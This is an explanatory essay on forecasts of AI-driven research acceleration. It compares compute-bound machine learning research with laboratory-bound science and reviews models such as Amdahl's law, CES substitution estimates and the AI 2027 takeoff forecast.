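# Compute-bound AI research and laboratory-bound science in forecasts of AI acceleration

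## Why fast forecasts put AI research first

Forecasts of AI acceleration try to predict how much AI will speed up scientific and technical research, which fields it will speed up, and in what order. In most of the fast forecasts, AI first accelerates research on AI itself, chiefly machine learning, and only later biology, chemistry and materials science. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example, written as a fictional timeline about a company called OpenBrain. Within a year, OpenBrain's AI systems go from expert coding to superhuman ability in every intellectual field, while factories and hospitals outside the company change little.

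The usual reason for putting AI research first is that machine learning experiments are computations. Their pace depends on the available chips, energy and running time, so this work is called compute-bound research. Research on new medicines or battery materials is laboratory-bound, because its claims have to pass tests on physical materials, living organisms or patients.

If forecasts are right that AI research will speed up before laboratory science, extremely capable AI could exist for a year or more before the world outside the data centres looks very different, and the effect on medicine would come late. The gap would be shorter if AI research has slow steps of its own.

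### One research cycle, followed twice

Most research is a cycle of having an idea, designing a test, running it, and using the result to come up with a better idea. Much of this cycle is cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that people or AI systems do when they read, propose ideas, design tests, write code and interpret results, and the rest is waiting for those results.

A researcher might suspect that a language model would learn more from the same text if the harder documents came later in training. Every step in testing this idea happens on a computer, but the researcher has to wait on chips twice. Reading about earlier attempts and writing the code might take a person several days, and AI can now do much of that far faster. The experiment then joins a queue for chips that other teams also want, and two small models have to be trained, one with the old ordering and one with the new.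 The results are numbers in a file, so comparing them is quick. But a gain on a small model can vanish on a large one, so validation, the test of whether the idea really works, requires a bigger run and a second wait. A footnote in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes an invented case in which a new design does well at small scale and then occupies a large part of the company's machines for about three weeks.

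Suppose a team suspects that blocking a certain protein would slow a tumour. Choosing the protein from the literature and designing a molecule on a screen are cognitive labour, and AI can help here much as it did with the training method. Then somebody has to make the molecule, grow cells and dose them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, gives rough durations in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*: days or even weeks for many procedures with cells and chemical reactions, months or more for animals, often years for human studies, and decades where the outcome itself is long-term. The results are also harder to analyse, because thousands of other processes in a living system can mimic or hide the effect. If the drug fails in patients, the team returns to the first step after waiting years for that result.

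AI research and laboratory science repeat the same steps but differ in what causes the delays. AI researchers wait for computers, and a richer laboratory can buy more of them. In laboratory science, much of the delay is the time taken by the process being studied.

### Amdahl's law, latency and throughput

A simple rule governs what faster thinking can do for either loop. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about parallel processors, is that the time the other parts take limits the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If thinking takes a share *p* of the total time, and AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, then

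speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes two years, one of thinking and one of waiting, so that *p* is one half. If thinking becomes infinitely fast, *p*/*s* falls to zero and the formula gives a speedup of 1 / 0.5, or 2. The project still takes a year unless the waiting is also shortened.

People disagree about that last condition. A better thinker may skip an experiment whose result is predictable, get two answers out of one run, or replace an expensive test with a cheap one. Each wait is then as long as before, but there are fewer of them, so the real gain exceeds the formula's ceiling. A ceiling calculated from today's shares of thinking and waiting therefore applies only to today's way of doing research. But some waiting, such as for cells to grow or for patients to be followed up, is irreducible time, meaning that no added intelligence or equipment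 shortens it within a given experiment. How much of a field's waiting is irreducible, and how many such waits must follow one another, matters more than the field's current share of waiting.

Throughput is the number of experiments that finish per week, and latency is the time a single experiment takes from start to result. If a cell experiment takes two weeks, a laboratory with one incubator gets one result every two weeks and a laboratory with fifty gets fifty. But if a question needs five experiments, each designed using the results of the last, the answer takes ten weeks in either laboratory. The larger laboratory may need fewer rounds if it runs many possible follow-up experiments at once, without waiting to learn which are worth running. Extra throughput can therefore partly make up for latency, but the first result still takes two weeks.

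Within limits, engineers can finish a machine learning training run sooner by spreading it over more chips, so money buys faster results as well as more experiments. In a biology lab, a second incubator makes room for more cells but doesn't make them grow faster.

### The order of events in *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, AI research accelerates first partly because the fictional company OpenBrain chooses to start there. From late 2025, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because it wants to beat its American competitors and China, and each part of its own research that it automates speeds up the rest. A company in a race would have this reason to start with its own research even if biology were just as easy to accelerate. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. *AI 2027* expresses this as a progress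 multiplier of 1.5, where the multiplier is how many times as fast a field advances with AI help as without it.

From there the milestones come quickly. The AI Futures Project dates them as follows in the version where nobody slows down:

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: AI does the best human coder's work on AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
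| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: the same for every cognitive task in AI research |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: AI is vastly better at AI research than the best human |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence: AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task |
| 2028 | New factories and laboratories go up in special economic zones; by the end of the year they turn out a million robots a month |
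| 2029 | Cures exist for most diseases |

The first four rows depend on a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. The general idea dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion". In the software version, better AI supplies more and better cognitive labour, which finds better algorithms. Those algorithms let the same chips produce stronger AI or run more copies of it, and the next round starts from a higher level. The loop accelerates only if each round's gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Otherwise it continues for a while and fades.

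Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, clearly explains why the scenario has AI rapidly speeding up AI research despite the bottlenecks sceptics expect. Alexander distinguishes two of these. AI progress would be held back mainly by a shortage of compute, and automation by regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Someone who takes both seriously would expect a slow spiral over decades, in which AI becomes a little cleverer, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and then becomes a little cleverer again.

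*AI 2027* argues that AI research can get past the first bottleneck, compute, because smarter researchers use the same chips more efficiently. Alexander says that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. Alexander grants that this is directionally correct, but argues that greater intelligence still speeds up research in many small ways when compute is held constant. He reasons that researchers who think faster must achieve at least something more. The forecasters also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no extra compute, and most answered "somewhat faster". In the forecast, these small gains compound into a takeoff of about a year.

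This evidence is thin, since the survey asked about a situation that none of the respondents had been in. Alexander describes the other part of the evidence as an armchair attempt to list possibilities. Even in the scenario, a shortage of compute for experiments keeps hundreds of thousands of fast-thinking AI researchers well short of the progress that their numbers would suggest.

If AI does get past the first bottleneck, though, it will already be superintelligent when it reaches the second and sets out to automate an otherwise ordinary human world. This is why the order of events matters so much to fast forecasters. They ask what a data centre full of superintelligences would do about drug development or robotics, rather than how quickly slightly better AI could reform the one or build the other. In Alexander's telling, the AIs begin with technologies that speed up everything later, such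 as humanoid robots, automated biology laboratories and 3D printers.

Alexander bases the speed of this second stage on wartime industry. The American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was producing a bomber an hour. *AI 2027* has superintelligence manage a comparable conversion in one year, though Alexander admits he is sceptical of this. But Ford was manufacturing an aircraft that another company had already designed and flown, so Willow Run is good evidence about how fast people can build a known thing and much weaker evidence about how fast a laboratory can find out whether an unknown molecule is safe.

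The scenario has a slight version of the same problem. In its 2028, new medicines appear every week and move through the American drug regulator faster than ever, though the process is still "excruciatingly slow". About a year later, most diseases have cures. The scenario doesn't follow any single drug through its trials in that interval, so it does little to explain how the wait became so short.

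### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's essay is about the stage that *AI 2027* covers only briefly. It starts from "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, runs as millions of copies, and can direct laboratory equipment or human staff from a computer. Once such a system exists, Amodei expects biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

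The more useful part for present purposes is the account of what would hold such a system back. Amodei borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, and asks how much one more unit of intelligence helps when something else is scarce. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots. Five things can play the part of the planes:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, hardware and people respond only so fast, and many experiments have to come one after another;
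- missing data, as in particle physics, where clever theorists cannot choose between theories without a bigger accelerator;
- intrinsic complexity, because some systems are chaotic and even a vastly better predictor sees only slightly further ahead;
- constraints from humans, among them trial law, habit and the behaviour of governments;
- physical laws, which are absolute.

Most of these limits are harder to get around in the short run than in the long run. AI might develop a cell-based test that replaces an animal experiment, or build the particle accelerator. Amodei expects the other factors to limit AI everywhere at first, and AI to gradually find ways around many of them.

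The argument for a tenfold acceleration starts with Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living systems, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. If the delay came from a lack of insight, more insight would have shortened it.

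CRISPR is a fair example, but choosing examples from ideas that worked favours the conclusion, because it is easy to find years in which nobody had thought of them. This selection leaves out ideas that looked just as good but failed in the laboratory, and for those the experiment was the slow part. Amodei calls the forecast a guess and does not claim that the method is rigorous.

The essay also argues that latency limits how fast progress can go. Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Some things cannot be deduced, so experiments and hardware need a certain number of rounds, and each round takes time, though massive parallel work may also be possible. Amodei is more hopeful than many about clinical trials. Much of their length comes from having to measure drugs that barely work, and trials of drugs with large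 effects go faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. If each drug takes about a year from start to finish, a few attempts still fit into a decade.

Amodei and *AI 2027* disagree about how much AI that improves AI will speed up other sciences. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei writes that such self-improvement will probably happen, but that its effect will be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will come to limit what smarter AI can achieve. In his view it changes the timetable of the other sciences rather little, whereas in *AI 2027* it determines when everything after it happens. Their dates reflect this disagreement. *AI 2027* has cures for most diseases two years after superintelligence arrives, while Amodei allows 5 to 10 years for a similar list, starting from AI that is already very strong.

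### Where the forecasts stand after November 2026

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely single year at publication, not a firm prediction. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the date was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that moving the story by a year or two after that would have meant a lot of rewriting.

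The group's forecasts moved later for a while. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario had predicted, a figure revised to about 75 per cent in July. In the spring the forecasts began to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI for coding. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little.

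In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said they now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their largest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of how much AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

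Several methods support the new date. Simple extrapolations of different trends, most of which leave out any further acceleration, put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only runs that match the acceleration they infer from METR's estimate, and a later median when they also require a match with slower progress in May. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the methods draw on the same recent stretch of fast progress. The model had not predicted that stretch. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration this large by November, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why it had been wrong. The surprise is a good reason to shorten the forecast, but also to put wide margins on it.

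Some observers expect fast progress, but not as fast as the new dates imply. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives somewhat less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if there were none by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also separates the time until an AI system has some ability from the time until it affects the physical world. The November dates are all for abilities, and none is for a drug or a new material.

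### The slow forecasters' view

The best-known slow forecast accepts that AI is powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but still count as "normal" in their sense. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find.

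The most recent statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published on the same day as the November forecasts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan hold that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI capabilities progress. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's transformative potential, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They use the term "technological determinists" for people who accept only the potential. Their example is the prediction by AI chief executives of a century's progress in a few years, and they link to Amodei's essay.

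The label fits Amodei imperfectly, because much of his essay is about limits, including human ones. The disagreement is over how fast intelligence can get around these limits. Kapoor and colleagues place the obstacle mostly downstream of research, in the organisations that would have to change before a capability had effects, so their view could hold even if AI research accelerated very rapidly. They list recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, among the things on which the world needs evidence. Their argument is separate from one about how long cells take to grow, and either could be right without the other.

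### Two questions for the evidence

AI research has physical limits too. Its experiments need no cells or patients, but they run on chips that have to be manufactured and powered, and the largest experiments take weeks. If extra cognitive labour can substitute for extra research compute (the computing capacity that an AI lab spends on experiments), the software loop can produce large gains on existing hardware. If the two have to grow together, AI research has a bottleneck of its own, and its lead over the other sciences is smaller than in the fast forecasts.

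Better AI improves reading, design and analysis in a biology laboratory almost at once, but by Amdahl's law this alone may speed up the research very little if most of the time is spent waiting. For the gains in AI research to carry over in full, AI has to reduce the number of experiments that must be done one after another, replace slow tests with quick ones that predict the same result, or build and run far more laboratories. Faster AI research is not evidence that AI can do any of these things.

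## Models of how far computing power limits AI research

Economists use a formula for cases where one input, such as thinking, partly makes up for a shortage of another, such as chips. Much of the dispute about whether AI research can accelerate on fixed hardware is over the value of one number in that formula.

### Labour, compute and the ceiling

The formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Economists normally use it to relate output to workers and machines. For AI research it becomes

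Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where

- Y is the pace of progress in AI software;
- K is research compute;
- L is cognitive labour, from people and AI together;
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute relative to labour;
- ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other.

If Y, K and L are set to 1 today, Y = 10 means progress ten times as fast as now. Instead of ρ, many papers use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can replace another and equals 1/(1 − ρ).

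If ρ is above zero, so that σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on progress. In that case, if K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the formula reduces to α^(1/ρ), which is the ceiling. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so unlimited labour of any quality would make AI software progress at most 32 times as fast as today. The ceiling is 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 2 at ρ = −1.

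| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottom row is Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting, because with ρ = −1 and equal weights the CES formula becomes 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). The top row, where ρ is zero, is the special case called Cobb-Douglas. It puts no ceiling on the pace of research, but each doubling of labour raises that pace by only about 40 per cent.

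A hundredfold increase in labour gives a pace of 6 at ρ = −0.2 and 10 at ρ = 0. These would be hard to tell apart in practice, but the pace has a ceiling only at ρ = −0.2. Even a good measurement of the early speed-up would therefore be little help in predicting where it stops.

### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Nobody has measured ρ for AI research well, so sceptics use estimates from the rest of the economy. Tom Davidson reviews this practice in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published as a rough note. Economists' estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The research group Epoch AI had used a value from American manufacturing (σ = 0.7, or ρ of about −0.4) to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

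Davidson thinks these estimates are a weak guide. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply cognitive labour by thousands or more. They also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers of the same kind, whereas AI workers would also get smarter and think faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually adapt their production methods to the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since finding out which new ways of doing research work requires trying them.

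More specific arguments concern what a laboratory could do with abundant labour and no new chips. It could test ideas on smaller models, check every experiment for bugs before launching it, stop a run as soon as the answer was clear, and think much harder about which experiments are worth the compute. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Some routes to better AI, such as better software around an existing model, also need little compute, and a laboratory needs only one route to work. In the CES formula, by contrast, every input is essential when ρ is negative.

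Davidson also argues that the real input to research is experiments, not compute, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. K in the formula then grows during the explosion even without new chips, and the ceiling rises with it.

For reasons like these, Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Davidson reaches this range partly by working back from the maximum speed that each value of ρ implies. He finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he rules out the values of ρ that imply them. This is a fair use of intuition, but it makes the resulting ceiling partly an assumption, and Davidson says that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. He estimates a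 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year on existing hardware.

The pessimistic numbers can also be checked against past growth in research inputs. Research compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers since the early 2010s. Suppose compute per researcher has risen ten-thousandfold. If the two inputs matter equally today and ρ is −0.5, then doubling the number of researchers at the start of that period would have sped up progress by less than 1 per cent. This is hard to believe, because a few human ideas, such as the transformer architecture of 2017, mattered so much in those years. If the inputs instead mattered equally at the start, labour must be the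 scarce one now, and the same ρ would give a ceiling of around 10,000 times today's pace. The pessimistic numbers look wrong in both cases, provided that raw compute is the right thing to count.

### Experiments near the frontier

A sceptic can answer that small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, so that only experiments near the size of the biggest training runs settle a question. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments that fixed hardware can run. An algorithm that doubles efficiency doubles the effective computing power of the research chips, but it also doubles the effective size of the frontier model.

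Davidson's Forethought note considers the objection that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck and gives two answers. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the laboratory's compute. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen considerably. Algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck, but it did not.

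The second answer depends on what measured algorithmic progress consists of. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of it may come from a handful of scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with training compute. If so, measured progress could have stayed fast because training runs kept growing, even as the number of large experiments fell. A laboratory with fixed hardware would lose that source of gains, which would make an explosion look less likely. Epoch AI also argues that earlier work underestimated the rate of software progress, which makes an explosion look more likely.

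The first answer is an empirical claim about how well small experiments predict large ones, which probably varies by type of research. A fix that makes training code run faster should also work well at large scale, but a new way of training a model on tasks lasting weeks may show no benefit in small experiments.

### Evidence from what AI companies bought

Companies' spending gives evidence about ρ. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company will shift towards chips to the extent that it can replace people with them, and hardly at all if it needs both in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this idea to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

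Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook. They took wages from financial statements where those existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Research compute was the hardest figure to find. According to a press report, OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its training spending, so they estimated every company's research compute in every year as a third of its estimated training compute.

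The first specification treats raw compute as the input:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

Here K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. σ is estimated at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and the ceiling would disappear.

The second specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. The change adds a term for training compute to the equation. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements, so extra labour without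 extra experiments would achieve nothing.

The same accounts can support both answers because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper per unit, but a frontier training run needs a hundred times as much of it. A frontier experiment then costs ten times what it did. If the company also spends a growing share of its budget on compute, it appears in the first specification to be buying more of an input that got cheaper, as it would if that input were a good substitute. In the second, it appears to be spending more on an input that got more expensive, because it could not do without it.

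Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. The data are better for the first, which uses raw compute, but they point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer. This test is weaker than it looks, because they set research compute at a third of the training compute they add. For the same reason, the second specification assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments per company never changed, and they warn that this could make its estimate badly wrong. In effect, that estimate depends on how headcount moved with prices.

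They report that other choices of data and method give similar results, and most do. Using only observations from 2020 onwards gives estimates of 1.49 and −0.77, and using only DeepMind's data gives 2.30 and about zero. But calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The finding that raw compute and labour are substitutes is therefore less secure than the estimate of 2.58 suggests.

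In Whitfill and Wu's model, the value of σ affects whether an initial speed-up can lead to a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible provided that the returns to research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops adding research effort, and an explosion requires each proportional improvement to make the next one easier. A fixed team of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

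### Human-only years in *AI 2027*

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more compute. They then divided that time by their guess of how many times faster AI would make the work. They did not estimate a production function.

| From | To | Human-only years (median) | Progress multiplier, start to end | Resulting years |
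|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

Nineteen years of work would take about nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and four weeks at 250. The multiplier rises during that work, so the simulation gives three to four months. The 95 years take about two months. In total, well over a century of human research takes roughly a year.

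To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field has accumulated about 10 years of research, measured at the 2025 rate, when AI matches a typical researcher at a leading company. They also assume that humans working alone would need 5 more years to build AI that matches the best researcher, which multiplies cumulative research by 1.5. They define the next gap as twice as large, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 years to almost 34, a difference of about 19. If the first step takes 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation gives 60. Their 80 per cent interval for this gap runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and for the 95-year gap from 2.4 to a million.

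Compute affects the model mainly through the multiplier of 25. If every researcher worked 30 times faster with the same chips, each hour of thought would have a thirtieth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate from informal polls of researchers that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22 per cent of normal, leaving a speed-up of about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one, then reduce the result to 26 because copies of one AI share blind spots. A survey-based method gave 24. A third method, which multiplied separate sources of improvement together, gave 417, which they set aside as too high.

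The CES formula helps gauge how optimistic this is. A 900-fold increase in labour (30 times as many researchers, 30 times as fast) brings a 21-fold gain before any adjustment for quality. With equal weights, that implies a ρ of about −0.06, closer to zero than any of the economic estimates. Labour alone could produce a multiplier of 2,000 only if ρ were above about −0.09.

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, most of the rise from 25 to 2,000 comes from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, rather than from labour. In a survey of eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer implied that a company whose staff all had the taste of its best researcher would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all had typical taste. The forecast applies this jump twice to get from 25 to about 250. It assumes that the pattern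 continues far beyond any human researcher, although nobody has data at that level.

### The bet against Amdahl's law

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that speed-ups this large require AI to accelerate practically every activity in AI development. These activities include collecting and cleaning data, building evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, as well as designing and running experiments. Its writer adds in the discussion below the essay that if, for example, AI is little help with 1 per cent of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster, however good AI is at everything else.

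Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued in defence that AI could more than double the pace of progress even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it. AI could choose much better experiments, so researchers would learn more from each one. According to the essay, this can happen, but better choices are unlikely to make up for every slow activity in a long and varied list.

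A commenter then pointed out that the forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as better than the best human at the job as a whole, and 30 times faster. Once such a system exists, humans no longer hold up any important research task. Whatever still limits progress must be something other than labour, and in AI research that is mostly compute. The author conceded that *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* had rested largely on a misunderstanding of the milestones, and agreed that the real disagreement was over how hard that milestone is to reach.

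The reply is correct, but only by definition. It assigns all the difficult tasks to the time before the milestone, for which the forecast allows a median of four human-only years, and to the question of compute, for which the forecast relies on the polls. Even the commenter thought the *AI 2027* multipliers were too high, but also thought the human-only times were somewhat too long, and on balance expected a slower takeoff.

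*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research before that milestone as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Progress in this period depends on two kinds of technological improvement, getting more AI research from each chip and shrinking the set of human-only tasks. The paper leaves out compute for experiments, which it notes could be a strong complement to labour and itself a bottleneck.

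### Later models with and without research taste

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's earlier timelines model counted only labour as an input to software progress. Its next model also counts experiment compute. The new model forecasts a later date for the superhuman coder, and this change accounts for about a year of the difference.

In the new model, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and finally improves itself after human researchers have become obsolete. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments the company runs, through a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function in which they are slight complements. Research taste then multiplies the value of those experiments. The CES function limits the number of experiments but does not limit research taste. As coding improves, further improvements matter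 less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, the result is what the modellers call a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes faster than the last through better taste alone. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling instead takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. A taste-only singularity does occur in 38 per cent of simulations, and 17 per cent are at least as aggressive as the *AI 2027* model. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimates the growth of taste from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures, so this is again an indirect inference about something few people have tried to measure.

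Thomas Kwa built a much simpler version for METR in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Its central equation is

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, S′ is its growth rate, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The model applies Amdahl's law strictly to tasks. Humans work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so their labour counts double at f = 0.5 and a hundredfold at f = 0.99. In the model, AI never automates every task, and research taste is not a separate factor.

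Kwa's model combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, which puts no ceiling on how far extra labour can speed up progress, but it assumes low returns to labour. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, automating 99 per cent of tasks multiplies effective labour by 100 but the pace of progress by only 2.5. Most of the remaining growth comes from chips, whose number grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median simulation still passes 99 per cent automation in 2032, and research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

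Kwa takes the METR model's result as a sign that very powerful AI is likely on medium timelines even without full automation or superhuman research taste. The result is less useful as evidence about fixed hardware, because the model holds nothing fixed. If chip supply stopped growing, the model would lose its largest source of progress.

### How large the speed-up might be

Forethought has made the most direct attempt to estimate the probability of acceleration with fixed compute. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared the growth of research effort in several fields of computing with the resulting software improvement. Software seemed to improve faster than effort grew. If AI labour rises in step with software, such returns could keep the feedback loop between the two accelerating.

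Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, turned this into a simulation. The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. It then keeps accelerating if r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is above 1, and slows if r is below 1.

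Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2, just above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started with 1.4, based on data on computer vision. They doubled this because better algorithms make AI more capable as well as reduce the computing power needed to run it, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by the time the explosion begins. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the median is weak evidence that the true value is above 1.

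The simulation gives about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means overall progress at recent rates. Because half of that progress came from more compute, three years of overall progress are equivalent to six years of software progress.

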